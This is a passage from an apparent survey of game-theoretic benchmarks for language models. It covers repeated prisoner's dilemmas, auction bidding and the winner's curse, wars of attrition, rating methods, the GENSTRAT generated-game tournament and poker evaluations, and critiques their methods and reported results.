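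Affonso's comparison across generations fits that explanation. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Scores for coordination and depth of reasoning varied far less between models. Claude 3 Haiku, the forgiving Claude model in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament, returned to cooperation 63% of the time after being exploited, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after only 4.5% of its opponents' defections. Different opponents and rules account for some of these changes, and Affonso's data can't show which part of training caused the rest. Still, the changes make it hard to treat a company's "strategic fingerprint" as a lasting trait.

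Disposition doesn't explain all of the models' behavior, because some also responded to the length of the game. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation fell from 85% to 2% when only the chance of the game ending changed, and Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in exactly the round where punishment became impossible. It remains unclear whether these models calculated what to do or had learned a rule to cooperate in long games and defect in short ones.

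A pair of items could settle that. Both would describe an opponent that never cooperates again after a single defection and give a 60% chance of another round. Only the payoff for mutual defection would differ.

| Plan | Mutual defection pays 1 | Mutual defection pays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Defect throughout | 6.5 | 8.0 |

The threshold moves from 1/2 to 2/3, so the best plan changes from cooperation to defection. A model that repeats the lesson of the tournaments, or that tends to cooperate regardless, will give the same answer both times. The tester should use neutral labels, tell the model to maximise its own points, and repeat the pair with unfamiliar payoffs. Another version can leave out the sentence about the opponent, so that the model has to infer the retaliation from play. Comparing the versions would show how much of any failure comes from the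 calculation and how much from inferring the opponent's strategy.

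## Scoring bids in auctions

A tester can measure a model's strategic reasoning more finely in an auction than in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the model makes a series of two-way choices and the best ones depend on its opponent. Each bidder in an auction has private information, usually how much the item is worth to them, and can bid any amount, so the tester can see whether a bid is slightly or badly wrong. Theory also gives an exact best bid under stated assumptions. The standard assumptions are that each bidder's value is drawn independently at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely, and that all bidders want the highest expected profit.

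### Three payment rules

In a sealed-bid auction, everyone bids at the same time and the highest bidder wins. The winner pays the second-highest bid in a second-price auction and their own bid in a first-price auction. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays their own bid, including the losers. The table gives the equilibrium bid for a bidder with value *v* among *n* bidders.

| Payment rule | Equilibrium bid | Bid at value 60 with two bidders |
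|---|---|---|
| Second-price | *v* | 60 |
| First-price | *v* × (*n* − 1)/*n* | 30 |
| All-pay | (*vⁿ*/100ⁿ⁻¹) × (*n* − 1)/*n* | 18 |

In a second-price auction, a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay, so bidding their full value for the item is a dominant strategy. In a first-price auction, a truthful bid earns nothing even when it wins. To profit, bidders have to bid less than their value, which is called shading.

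Take the first-price case with two bidders and a value of 60. The rival bids half its own value, so its bids range evenly from 0 to 50, and a bid of *b* in that range wins with probability *b*/50. The expected profit is (60 − *b*) × *b*/50:

- a bid of 30 earns 30 × 0.6 = 18
- a bid of 40 earns 20 × 0.8 = 16
- a bid of 60 always wins and earns 0

Regret is the expected profit a bidder gives up by not making the best bid, given how rivals bid. In this example, it is 0, 2 and 18. Experimental economists also use the word for the profit a bidder missed in a single auction. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) simulates an experiment in which bidders see this "loser's regret". Someone who bids 30 and loses to a bid of 35 has missed a profit of 25 in that sense, although 30 was the right bid.

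In the all-pay version, a bid of 18 also wins with probability 0.6. The expected profit is again 0.6 × 60 − 18 = 18, but with probability 0.4 the bidder pays 18 and gets nothing.

### The winner's curse

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows exactly how much. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) discusses a second-price experiment from 1997 in which two bidders each saw a private number between 1 and 4, and the item was worth the sum of the two numbers.

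A bidder who sees a 2 expects the other number to average 2.5, and so might bid 4.5. If the rival reasons the same way, this bidder wins only when the rival's number is below 2. The price is then the rival's number plus 2.5, but the item is worth the rival's number plus 2, so the bidder loses 0.5 on every win. This is the winner's curse, in which a bidder pays too much by ignoring that winning is evidence that the rival saw a lower number.

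In equilibrium, each player bids twice their own number, which is what the item would be worth if the two bidders tied. A player whose number is 2 therefore bids 4, instead of the naive bid of 4.5. Experienced people still make the mistake, and the formula fitted to their bids gives 4.67 for the same number, even higher than the naive bid.

In *The Winner's Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation* (2026), winning is good news about the item's value when two bidders are more likely to have different tastes than the same ones. Such a game could reveal whether a model has merely learned to bid less whenever a value is uncertain. Private-value auctions are another useful control because they have no winner's curse. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of takeover auctions, includes one to check that its results don't depend on the common value.

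### AucArena

An early auction benchmark, AucArena, ranked models by profit instead of comparing their bids with a known best bid. In *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had each model compete against GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo for ten items in open auctions with rising bids. Each bidder had $20,000 or $40,000, and every item was worth twice its starting price. GPT-4 generally did best among the models, but a simple program that always made the smallest allowed raise, up to a fixed limit per item, beat most of them in most settings.

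To create a winner's curse, AucArena gives bidders estimates 10% above the true value. However, every bidder's estimate is inflated by the same percentage, so a bidder learns nothing about the item from winning. A bidder that doesn't know about the inflation can't use reasoning to avoid overpaying. AucArena therefore tests budgeting and restraint more than the inference that makes common-value auctions hard.

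Newer benchmarks for complicated markets still lack a formula for the best bid, but they can use stronger baselines. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) compares its models with two standard learning algorithms that have the same available actions.

### Comparing bids with the formula

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' bids with theoretical bids. In each auction, three copies of the same model bid with private values from 0 to 49 and an instruction to maximise expected profit. The score is the average distance from the theoretical bid, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The researchers estimated the figures for human bidders from statistics in older experiments.

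| Bidder | First-price, private values | Second-price, private values | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8 | 5.7 | 47.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 | 60.0 | 40.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 | 54.1 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 | 59.5 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | 30.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 54.9 | 53.7 | 32.3 |

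GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, bid almost exactly as theory prescribes when values were private. In first-price auctions, the three larger models without built-in reasoning did only about as well as a bidder who always offers half the value. With three bidders, the right bid is two thirds of the value, so always offering half would give an error of 25%.

Distance also doesn't show how much an error reduces expected profit. Most of GPT-4o's errors in first-price auctions were overbids. Against equilibrium rivals, it would lose nearly 40% of its expected profit if all its bids were 27.6% too high, but only about 19% if they were all too low by the same proportion. A tester who has the rivals' bidding rule can avoid this problem by computing regret.

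The human first-price figure is doubtful. Shah and colleagues base it on auctions with five bidders and treat people's bids as close to their full values, which would indeed give about 25%. But this contradicts their table of fitted parameters, in which 75% of those bids are at equilibrium.

An early version of the study, *Evidence from the Synthetic Laboratory*, emphasised how much the models resembled people. The current version is more cautious, and reports that even the direction of the models' errors often differs from people's. In second-price auctions with independent values, about 92% of people's untruthful bids were too high, whereas 81% of GPT-4o's were too low. Shah and colleagues argue that models can still be used to learn which auction formats people will find harder. They also found no sign that GPT-4o improved over 15 rounds with feedback.

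The auction's format and description also affected error. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, which gives bidders the same incentives as a second-price auction. GPT-4o's error was 0.8% in that format, compared with 10.7% for sealed bids with the same values. Describing a sealed bid as the price at which to leave a clock auction cut GPT-4o's error from 11.8% to 6.2% but raised Gemini's from 5.0% to 9.3%.

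GPT-5-mini stated the right strategy for the clock auction but never completed the series of stay-or-leave decisions. Shah and colleagues left its results blank, which is the right way to treat missing bids. (A later section describes a parser that filled them in with the equilibrium bid.)

### Losses in common-value auctions

The benchmark behind GPT-5-mini's 30.2% is unclear, so the figure may not show, as it seems to, that a model can master private-value auctions and still fall for the winner's curse. Shah and colleagues describe the benchmark as based on profits in one place and on bids in another. Their printed bid formula assumes that errors in the bidders' signals are small compared with the range of possible values, but in their simulations the value lies between 20 and 29 and the signals are off by up to 20. With those numbers and three bidders, the formula always gives a bid above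 29, so a winner who follows it loses money.

GPT-4o's profits are better evidence because they don't depend on a formula. In first-price auctions, the winner lost an average of 2.54 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven. This fits the theory, since outbidding six rivals suggests a lower value for the item than outbidding three. People in a 1986 experiment showed the same pattern, losing $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. In second-price auctions, GPT-4o's winners gained 1.30 with four bidders but lost 2.83 with seven.

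### When the chances of winning are known

A bidder may deviate from the formula because it has different beliefs about its rivals. Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, ruled out this explanation by telling six small open reasoning models the estimated chance of winning with each of five or seven possible bids. The models only had to calculate (value − bid) × chance of winning and pick the bid with the largest result. The researchers based the chances on eBay closing prices and scored the choices on other auctions from the same data.

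Without any reasoning, the models earned 72–78% of the best possible profit, little better than the 71% from choosing at random. After exactly 768 tokens of reasoning, they earned 83–95%. When five of the models could reason for as long as they chose, up to 4,096 tokens, they earned 96–98%, compared with 98% for an exact calculator. A test with a low token limit would therefore have underestimated how well the models can bid.

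Arithmetic errors were rare in five of the six models. More often, a model ran out of space or chose a different bid from the one its own calculations had correctly ranked first. Models that answered wrongly tended to choose the highest bid on the list, regardless of its position. A higher bid wins more often, but the prompt told the models to maximise expected profit, so caution would not justify that choice.

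Much of Phi-4-mini-reasoning's apparent failure came from how the researchers asked for its answer. When they marked the end of its reasoning before asking, it recovered 84% of the calculator's advantage, up from 42%.

### Contests in which losers pay

All-pay auctions are a common model of conflict between states because the loser of an arms race or a war doesn't get its spending back. The prize is whatever the states are fighting over, and each state's bid is what it spends trying to get it.

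In a war of attrition, both sides keep paying until one gives up, so each pays what the loser was willing to spend. If two players have private values drawn evenly from 0 to 100, a player with value *v* should hold out until its costs reach

−*v* − 100 × ln(1 − *v*/100),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a value of 60 the limit is about 32, but for a value of 90 it is about 140. It can be rational to spend more than the prize is worth because past spending is gone either way, and the rival may be about to quit. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) examines whether language models persist with failing courses of action, as people often do. In a war of attrition, a tester needs to calculate the stopping point before calling persistence a mistake.

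The dollar auction is a related game in which the highest bidder wins a dollar but the top two bidders both pay their bids. A player who has bid 95 cents and faces a bid of a dollar loses 95 cents by quitting, but only 5 cents by winning with a bid of $1.05. The rival then faces the same choice.

There is very little evidence on how language models play these games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* found no published comparison of models and people in all-pay auctions, or in Tullock contests, where spending more raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. Zhang and Sarkar's tests included an all-pay auction, but they measured responses to opponents with different depths of reasoning, not equilibrium bidding. A small experiment also tested GPT-3.5 in a dollar auction. No published benchmark appears to score a model's all-pay bids against the formula above.

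In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) had two copies of Gemma 3 12B play a war of attrition for a prize of 5. Before training, the players often surrendered at the same moment, so both paid and neither won. After training on strategic games, this never happened. But they were testing a training method, and the game is a poor model of a costly war because the cost of continuing starts at 2 and halves each round. After three rounds a player has paid 3.5 and can pay at most 0.5 more, so it should hold out if the rival has even a 10% chance of quitting.

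The handling of errors makes the results harder to interpret. The program treated an invalid reply as a decision to continue, and counted reaching round 30 as a surrender by both sides. Huh and Mohapatra acknowledge that this increased the number of mutual surrenders at the end.

### Recall, risk and beliefs about rivals

The first-price formula is standard in auction textbooks, so GPT-5-mini could have memorized it. Memorization can't fully explain its result, though, because the formula must also have been in GPT-4o's training data, and GPT-4o still missed by 27.6%. That error is evidence against the theory in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, which predicts almost no error in games whose solutions are in the training data.

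A correct bid also doesn't show that a model accounted for its rival's behavior. In the two-bidder example, 30 is the best bid against a rival that offers any fixed share of its value from 30% to 100%. A tester can check whether the model responds to its rival by telling it that the rival's bids are spread evenly between 20 and 50. The best bid is then 40, with an expected profit of 13.3, compared with 10 for the textbook bid of 30.

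This property also makes GPT-4o's first-price errors harder to excuse. Even if it expected its rivals to bid 85% of their values, its best bid would still have been two thirds of its own value. Beliefs about rivals matter more in the common-value example. Against a naive rival, a bidder who sees a 2 should bid below 3.5 to avoid winning, while the equilibrium bid of 4 sometimes wins, at a loss. In that game, a tester should compute regret from the rival's actual strategy.

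Risk aversion can also justify a high bid. In the first-price example, 40 is the right bid for someone who values money by its square root, meaning that four times the profit is only twice as good. It is also the equilibrium bid with three bidders, so a model could bid 40 out of caution or because it miscounted its rivals. An instruction to maximise expected profit rules out caution as a correct reason, but the rest of the prompt must not undermine that instruction. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) used one prompt that stressed the savings from bidding low and another that stressed the better chance of winning from bidding high. Both statements are true, but the first could push a model to bid lower and the second to bid higher.

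All-pay auctions are a harder test of whether a model has worked out the incentives. If a third bidder joins, a bidder with a value of 60 should cut its bid from 18 to 14.4, because it is now less likely to win and must pay its bid even if it loses. A bidder with a value of 90 should raise its bid from 40.5 to 48.6. A model that has learned only that more competition means higher bids will get the first case wrong.

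## Rating play in sequential games

The auction formulas give the right number for a single decision. In a hand of poker or a game of Connect Four, a player makes several decisions that depend on each other, and hardly any such game has a formula for the best move. Testers can match the model against a fixed opponent, such as a search program, match models against each other, or solve the game by computer and compare each move with the solution.

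All three methods have weaknesses. A fixed opponent keeps scores comparable over time, but it can't separate models that all beat it or all lose to it. Matches between models rank them but don't show whether any of them plays well. An exact solution shows how much value each move loses, but testers can compute one only for fairly small games. It also rates every move on the assumption that the rest of the game will follow the equilibrium.

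### From results to ratings

The simplest score against a fixed opponent is relative advantage, which Duan and colleagues calculate as wins minus losses, divided by wins plus losses. A model that wins 30 matches and loses 20 scores (30 − 20)/(30 + 20) = 0.2.

Bradley–Terry ratings combine results against many opponents. Each player has a strength, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths *a* and *b*:

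P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*))).

If model A has a relative advantage of 0.2 over model B, it wins 60% of their matches, and its rating is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula on a different scale, where this lead is 70 points. If B also beats model C 60% of the time, A's rating is 0.81 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that A will win 69% of their matches, even if they have never played each other.

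Ratings fail to predict results when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose three programs play rock, paper, scissors, and each always makes a different choice. Each beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating, even though the winner of every match is predictable. If the tester adds a second program that always plays scissors, the rock player's rating rises and the paper player's falls, although neither has changed. A rating describes a player relative to a particular set of opponents, so a leaderboard should come with a table of who played whom and how often.

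Testers also have to decide whether to count wins or chips. A poker player who folds 60 hands, losing one chip each time, and wins two chips in each of the other 40 is 20 chips ahead, but counting wins gives that player a relative advantage of −0.2. Duan and colleagues count wins in Kuhn poker, where folding a bad hand is often right even though it counts as a loss.

### The search programs of 2024

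The defeats by a search program mentioned at the start came in the four of GTBENCH's ten games that have no chance or hidden information: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Nim and Breakthrough. Duan and colleagues had each model play 50 matches of each game against Monte Carlo tree search, moving first in half of them. Before each move, this program tries out its options by playing the game to the end 1,000 times. Every model scored −1, regardless of how the researchers prompted it.

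A score of −1 means that a model lost every match, though any careful player can draw at tic-tac-toe. A model that drew half its matches and lost the rest would have scored −0.5. The same models scored well above zero against an opponent that moved at random. Because the stronger opponent was too strong for ranking the models and the random one was too weak to show much skill, the researchers also used GPT-3.5-turbo as an opponent. Against it, GPT-4 averaged 0.13 over the games, Llama-3-70B 0.04 and Llama-2-70B −0.20.

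The researchers reviewed GPT-4's mistakes by hand and found that the largest group (45%) were moves that didn't fit the model's own sensible plan. In Breakthrough, for example, it planned to stop a frontal attack but chose pieces at the back that couldn't stop it. In a third of the mistakes, it overlooked an immediate win or loss.

Duan and colleagues also conclude that the models were competitive in games with chance or hidden information, because their scores there were mostly close to zero. The evidence is weak, because luck pulls every score towards zero and a search program that is nearly perfect at Connect Four may be a weak opponent at poker. In Liar's Dice, which the researchers describe as having very little randomness with two players, the models again scored close to −1.

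The Elo ratings show how unstable a ranking based on a few games can be. Llama-3-70B came second overall, 15 points behind GPT-4, which would be expected to win 52% of games between them. But at tic-tac-toe, Llama-3-70B had the lowest rating of the six models, and CodeLlama-34B, fourth overall, had the highest. All six models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their results don't indicate how current models would perform.

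### Games from a generator

*GENSTRAT* replaces the fixed list of games with a program that makes new ones. The first version, from May 2026, covered nine models. The revision described here adds three from September 2026.

The program assembles two-player betting games from parts: a deck, private hands, rounds of betting, auctions, simultaneous choices, chances to peek at cards, and conditions that determine which round comes next. It can rebuild the same game from the stored settings and a whole-number seed. Each part comes with its own text, so the program can also write the rulebook that the model receives as its instructions.

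The game with seed 4643 has eight cards, the tens, jacks, queens and kings of two suits. Each player starts with ten chips, pays three into the pot and gets three cards. A player with certain combinations of suits secretly sees one of the opponent's cards. Between the two rounds of betting, both players may take another look, with a 50% risk of losing a chip, and both draw a card. The higher total wins, but each king loses three points and a pair of jacks gains three. A king therefore counts 10, the same as a ten, and two jacks (25) beat two queens (24), so someone relying on ordinary poker instincts would misjudge many hands.

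Most random combinations of rules make poor games. The researchers simulated 2,000 deals of each candidate with random moves and rejected it if

- the players made more than ten moves each on average
- one seat won more than 65% of the decided deals
- more than 40% of its conditions were almost always or almost never true
- play rarely reached more than 20% of its phases
- some branch could never occur.

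Only 2,000 of 12,351 seeds passed. The researchers picked 50 of these by repeatedly adding the game least like those already chosen. The benchmark therefore covers the generator's range but over-represents unusual games.

When rules are written automatically, the rulebook may not match the program that runs the game. Of the 50 rulebooks, 34 left out or misstated a detail, such as whether an auction prize is a random card, and a bug in the game engine affected about 1% of matches. Both players read the same rulebook and swap seats, which limits the effect of these errors. In reruns with corrected rules, no model moved by more than one rank.

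One of their checks is worth copying. A model from another family rebuilds the game from the rulebook alone, and a program compares the rebuilt version with the original. When the researchers planted rule changes, this check caught 66 of the 68 that affected play and flagged none of the harmless ones. TMGBench's faulty coffee-shop story needed the same check.

### Five kinds of complexity

The researchers measured each game on five axes by simulating simple players, without using any results from language models.

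| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations players meet in 3,000 random deals, on a logarithmic scale |
| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between actions depends on unseen cards and later play |
| Opponent dependence | How much that comparison depends on who the opponent is |
| Information | How much a search program loses if it ignores its own cards when planning |
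| Precision | How much it costs to choose a neighbouring action, such as a slightly larger bet |

Temporal contingency turned out to matter most. Suppose, for example, that a bet leaves a player 6 chips up if the rest of the deal goes well and 2 down if it goes badly, and the two are equally likely. A check leaves the player 2 up either way. Both actions average 2, and the four results have a variance of 8. Half of that variance arises because the average result is higher when the deal goes well (4 against 0). The other half arises because betting is better when the deal goes well and checking is better when it goes badly. The game's temporal contingency score at this decision is the share of the variance from this second source, 0.5. If betting were better by the same amount in both cases, the score would be 0.

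The measure doesn't isolate planning, despite its name. The researchers point out that guessing the side of a hidden coin would get the maximum score of 1, although the game has only one move and nothing to plan.

### The tournament

Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Each match was a single deal, and every pair of models played each deal twice with the seats swapped, so that neither profited from better cards. The researchers then fitted a version of Bradley–Terry that uses chips instead of wins:

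margin = *a* − *b* + luck.

The margin is one player's gain minus the other's, so winning 3 chips counts as 6. The ratings sum to zero. In the table, "hardest" means the eight most complex games, and an asterisk marks the models added in September.

| Model | Rating, 50 games | 95% interval | Rating, 8 hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra* | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 | +1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 | +1.22 |
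| Gemini 3.8 Flash* | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 | +0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 | +1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 | +0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1* | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 | +1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 | −1.07 |
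| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 | −1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 | −4.05 |

The gap of 3.28 between top and bottom means that GPT-6 Astra should win about 1.6 chips per deal from Llama. The broad groups are reliable, since they stayed the same when any single game was removed, but the order at the top is not. Astra met only four of the other eleven models. It was level with GPT-5.4 (a margin of +0.02) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.05), and is first largely because it beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.84. Fable in turn beat GPT-5.4 by 0.44, but over only 80 pairs of deals (a later section discusses how many matches are needed to establish a gap).

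Adding or removing an opponent also changes the ratings. Without Llama, Astra's rating falls from 0.72 to 0.50 and GPT-5.4's from 0.64 to 0.41. Nearly all of this drop occurs because the ratings must sum to zero, so removing Llama's, the lowest, lowers the others. Ratings from two tournaments with different entrants therefore aren't comparable, even if the games are the same.

A three-card game shows how much a single opponent can affect a rating. Both players know who holds the queen, so a bet against the queen comes from the jack or the king. Astra and GPT-5.4 both worked out the equilibrium strategy in writing, which is to always bet with the king and bluff with the jack 9 times in 13. Astra bluffed, but Llama called with the queen every time. Astra still had an average margin of 0.90 in this game, but its rating was −0.95. Judging from these numbers, Llama was its only opponent, and an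 average model would have had a margin of 1.85 against Llama. At equilibrium, bluffing with the jack does no worse than not bluffing, so comparing Astra's play with an exact solution would not have penalized its bluffs.

Ranking models by wins instead of chips changes the order noticeably (the rank correlation is 0.77), because it favours models that often win small pots. The choice of games usually has a small effect. Leaderboards from 12 randomly chosen games typically had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the full leaderboard. With five games the figure was 0.89, though some sets of five could give less than 0.7.

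### Do harder games separate the models?

The gap between the highest and lowest ratings grows from 3.3 on all 50 games to 5.6 on the eight hardest. Llama alone doesn't account for this, since the gap among the other eleven models also grows, from 1.27 to 2.74.

The comparison has two problems. First, the researchers chose the weights in their complexity score partly according to which games separated the models, which guaranteed some widening. They addressed this well. The spread was still 5.2 when they learned the weights on half the games and applied them to the rest, or when they picked the eight games by temporal contingency alone. Second, harder games can have larger stakes. Dividing each game's margins by how much they vary under random play reduces the factor to 1.35, and a stricter correction reduces it to 1.12, with an interval that barely excludes 1. So harder games do separate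 the models more, but perhaps not by much once the stakes are equal.

More than half of the weakest models' chip deficit came from deals in which they held weak cards, and the simple error of calling a bet with those cards lost them the most chips. The leading models seldom made this error and differed from each other mainly in hard games with high temporal contingency.

The first version of *GENSTRAT* described the GPT and Claude models it tested as noticeably more erratic than Gemini 3.1 Pro across similar games. The revised version corrects for sampling noise and drops this claim. The three models now score 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08 for erratic play, and the researchers say they can't resolve differences below about 0.1.

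### Against the exact solution

The researchers solved 27 of the 50 games, 26 of them exactly, and had ten models play both seats against the equilibrium strategy. Because the players swap seats, the best possible average result is to break even. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (interval −0.24 to 0.28), while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal.

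Scoring each decision is more precise than scoring whole deals. The researchers computed the regret of 66,306 tournament decisions in 24 of the solved games. GPT-6 Astra made zero-regret moves 99.1% of the time overall and at least 98.6% of the time at every level of difficulty. Most other frontier models fell to between 87% and 95% on the hardest games the researchers could score. The baseline for these percentages is high, since even the weakest models made zero-regret moves 89% of the time in the easiest third of the games and 69% in the hardest.

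A model can break even against an equilibrium strategy and still be predictable. To measure how much an opponent could gain from this, the researchers took situations in which the equilibrium strategy mixes between moves and gave each model the identical prompt ten times. Astra changed its answer in only 9% of these situations. The researchers then calculated what an opponent could gain by exploiting the habit if all of the model's other moves stayed at equilibrium. The gain was about 0.02 chips per deal against Astra, 0.06 against the leading models on average and 0.13 against the weakest. Predictability was therefore a real flaw in these games, but opponents could gain little from it. They could gain much more in Foster's matching game, because the whole game consists of one mixed choice.

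The exact method could rarely be used on the hardest games, where it would be most useful. Nearly all of the other 23 games were too large to solve on one machine, and a sample of play from just one of the hardest passed through millions of situations. In the hardest third of the benchmark, the researchers could score decisions in only two games. Astra's near-perfect record therefore comes mostly from games that no longer separate the leading models well. In the other games, its play can be judged only against that of its rivals.

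### Playing against a known program

An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it doesn't earn the most from an opponent who makes mistakes. To test whether models could do better when they knew how the opponent played, the researchers had three models write complete playing programs for 20 of the games. Other models then played against these programs. Their prompt included the program and a plain description of what it did in one condition, and only the rulebook in the other.

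Disclosing the program raised the margin by 0.72 chips per game on the same deals, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.30. GPT-5.4 gained 0.87, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.90 and Llama gained 0.45, but only GPT-5.4's gain was statistically significant on its own.

For five solved games, the researchers could also compute the best and worst possible responses to each program. They scaled the results from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), like the rescaled payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma.

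| Model | Program disclosed | Program hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Values above 1 are sampling error. When shown the opponent's program, four of the five models came close to the best response, which is strong evidence that they can turn a description of an opponent into the right play. Llama made no use of the program in these games.

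The hidden scores don't show a failure to adapt, mainly because every match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier ones. They could learn how an opponent played only from a few moves within the deal. The tournament had the same limit. A player who knows nothing about an opponent can't be expected to find the best response to it, and even a perfect equilibrium player would score below 1 unless the program played so well that the equilibrium was a best response.

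An easy extension would test learning directly, which would be useful because Zhang and Sarkar found models weaker at inferring a strategy than at responding to one. A tester could have the model play 40 deals against the same hidden program, show it the record of earlier deals, and track its score on the 0-to-1 scale. GPT-5.4 should start near 0.81, and the disclosed condition shows that it could reach 1. A control run without the record would show how much of any rise comes from learning.

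The design also explains why reasoning about the opponent seemed not to help. The researchers had a language model grade 9,778 samples of written reasoning from 0 to 3 for attention to the player's own cards, to later moves and to the opponent. Each extra point for reasoning about one's own cards was associated with a gain that was 1.15 chips larger in the third of games that depended most on private information than in the other games. For planning, the gain per point was 0.93 chips larger in the third with the highest temporal contingency than in the rest. Reasoning about the opponent showed no such difference. But when the simulated players met each other, the interplay between their strategies typically accounted for only 0.06% of the variation in results, so there was little to gain from modelling the opponent.

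The two positive findings are also less robust than they look. They held under four different judges but disappear if the games are sorted by the first version's six axes instead of the current five. The judges do at least assess the content of the reasoning, whereas Cipolina-Kun and colleagues classify reasoning by keywords, so a model that wrote "I can't tell what my opponent has" would get credit for modelling its opponent.

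Letting models reason more raised their winnings in all four model families the researchers tested, by 0.06 to 0.53 chips per game. Only the gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro was significant, and it came from just three games.

### Poker

Poker has excellent computer opponents, which provide a fixed standard for rating language models. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, ICLR 2026) uses two versions of the game: Leduc hold'em, a miniature game with six cards, and limit Texas hold'em, which has a full deck and fixed bet sizes. Two of the opponents, NFSP and DQN, learned to play by trial and error. Another, CFR+, repeatedly plays against itself and shifts towards actions that would have done better, so that its average play converges to the equilibrium. For the larger game, the study used DeepCFR, an approximation of the same method. The table shows chips won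 or lost over 100 games.

| Model | Leduc, NFSP | Leduc, DQN | Leduc, CFR+ | Limit, DQN | Limit, DeepCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −57.5 | −93 | −68.5 | −188 | −101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +24.5 | −18 | −25 | −53.5 | −57.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +41.5 | +60.5 | −24 | 0 | −205 |
| GPT-4o | +34 | +53 | −8 | −45.5 | −167 |
| o4-mini | +11 | +20 | −8 | +111 | −117 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with solver | +11.5 | +18 | −3 | +63 | −5 |

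All eight models in the study lost to CFR+ and DeepCFR, and the small ones clearly played badly. The evidence that the larger models played badly in Leduc is weak, because a loss of 8 chips over 100 games averages 0.08 chips per game, and a single game can move up to 14. In the limit game one pot can move 99 chips, so one or two large pots could account for o4-mini's result against DQN.

Dai and colleagues infer that large models can exploit opponents who stray from equilibrium, but winning against such opponents doesn't prove exploitation, because an equilibrium player also gains from their blunders. Against DQN in Leduc, the solver-assisted player, a rough stand-in for equilibrium play, won 18 chips, and GPT-4.1-mini won 60.5. The difference could reflect exploitation, but over 100 games it could also be luck.

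Dai and colleagues trace the losses to three flaws: using rules of thumb instead of calculating, making factual mistakes, and acting against their own reasoning. GPT-4o wanted to fold a king and a ten because it judged them weak, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. The smallest Qwen model reasoned correctly that it should fold and then raised. This resembles the mismatches between plan and move in GTBENCH, and the bidders who ranked the bids correctly but didn't choose the top one. The scores for these flaws deserve less weight because they come from only 20 samples per model, and GPT-4.1-mini, one of the contestants, was the judge.

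ToolPoker, in the last row of the table, is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to consult a poker solver. It nearly broke even with CFR+ and DeepCFR. The same model trained on expert play and reasoning, but without the solver, lost 34 chips to CFR+ and 70 to DeepCFR. Since the solver returns the recommended action, ToolPoker's results mainly show that a small model can learn to query a solver and follow its recommendation. Despite its title, the study involved no professional players.

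All of these models predate 2026. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) is a better measure of current models, and it covers several, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4. Each model plays against the same superhuman program, which approximates equilibrium play in no-limit Texas hold'em, where players may bet any amount. This program beat Slumbot, previously the strongest such opponent open to the public, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, plus or minus 4.1 (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). The benchmark corrects for luck with AIVAT, which estimates how much of each result came from chance events such as the cards and subtracts it, without favouring either player on average. With this correction, the benchmark needs only a tenth as many hands to reach the same certainty.

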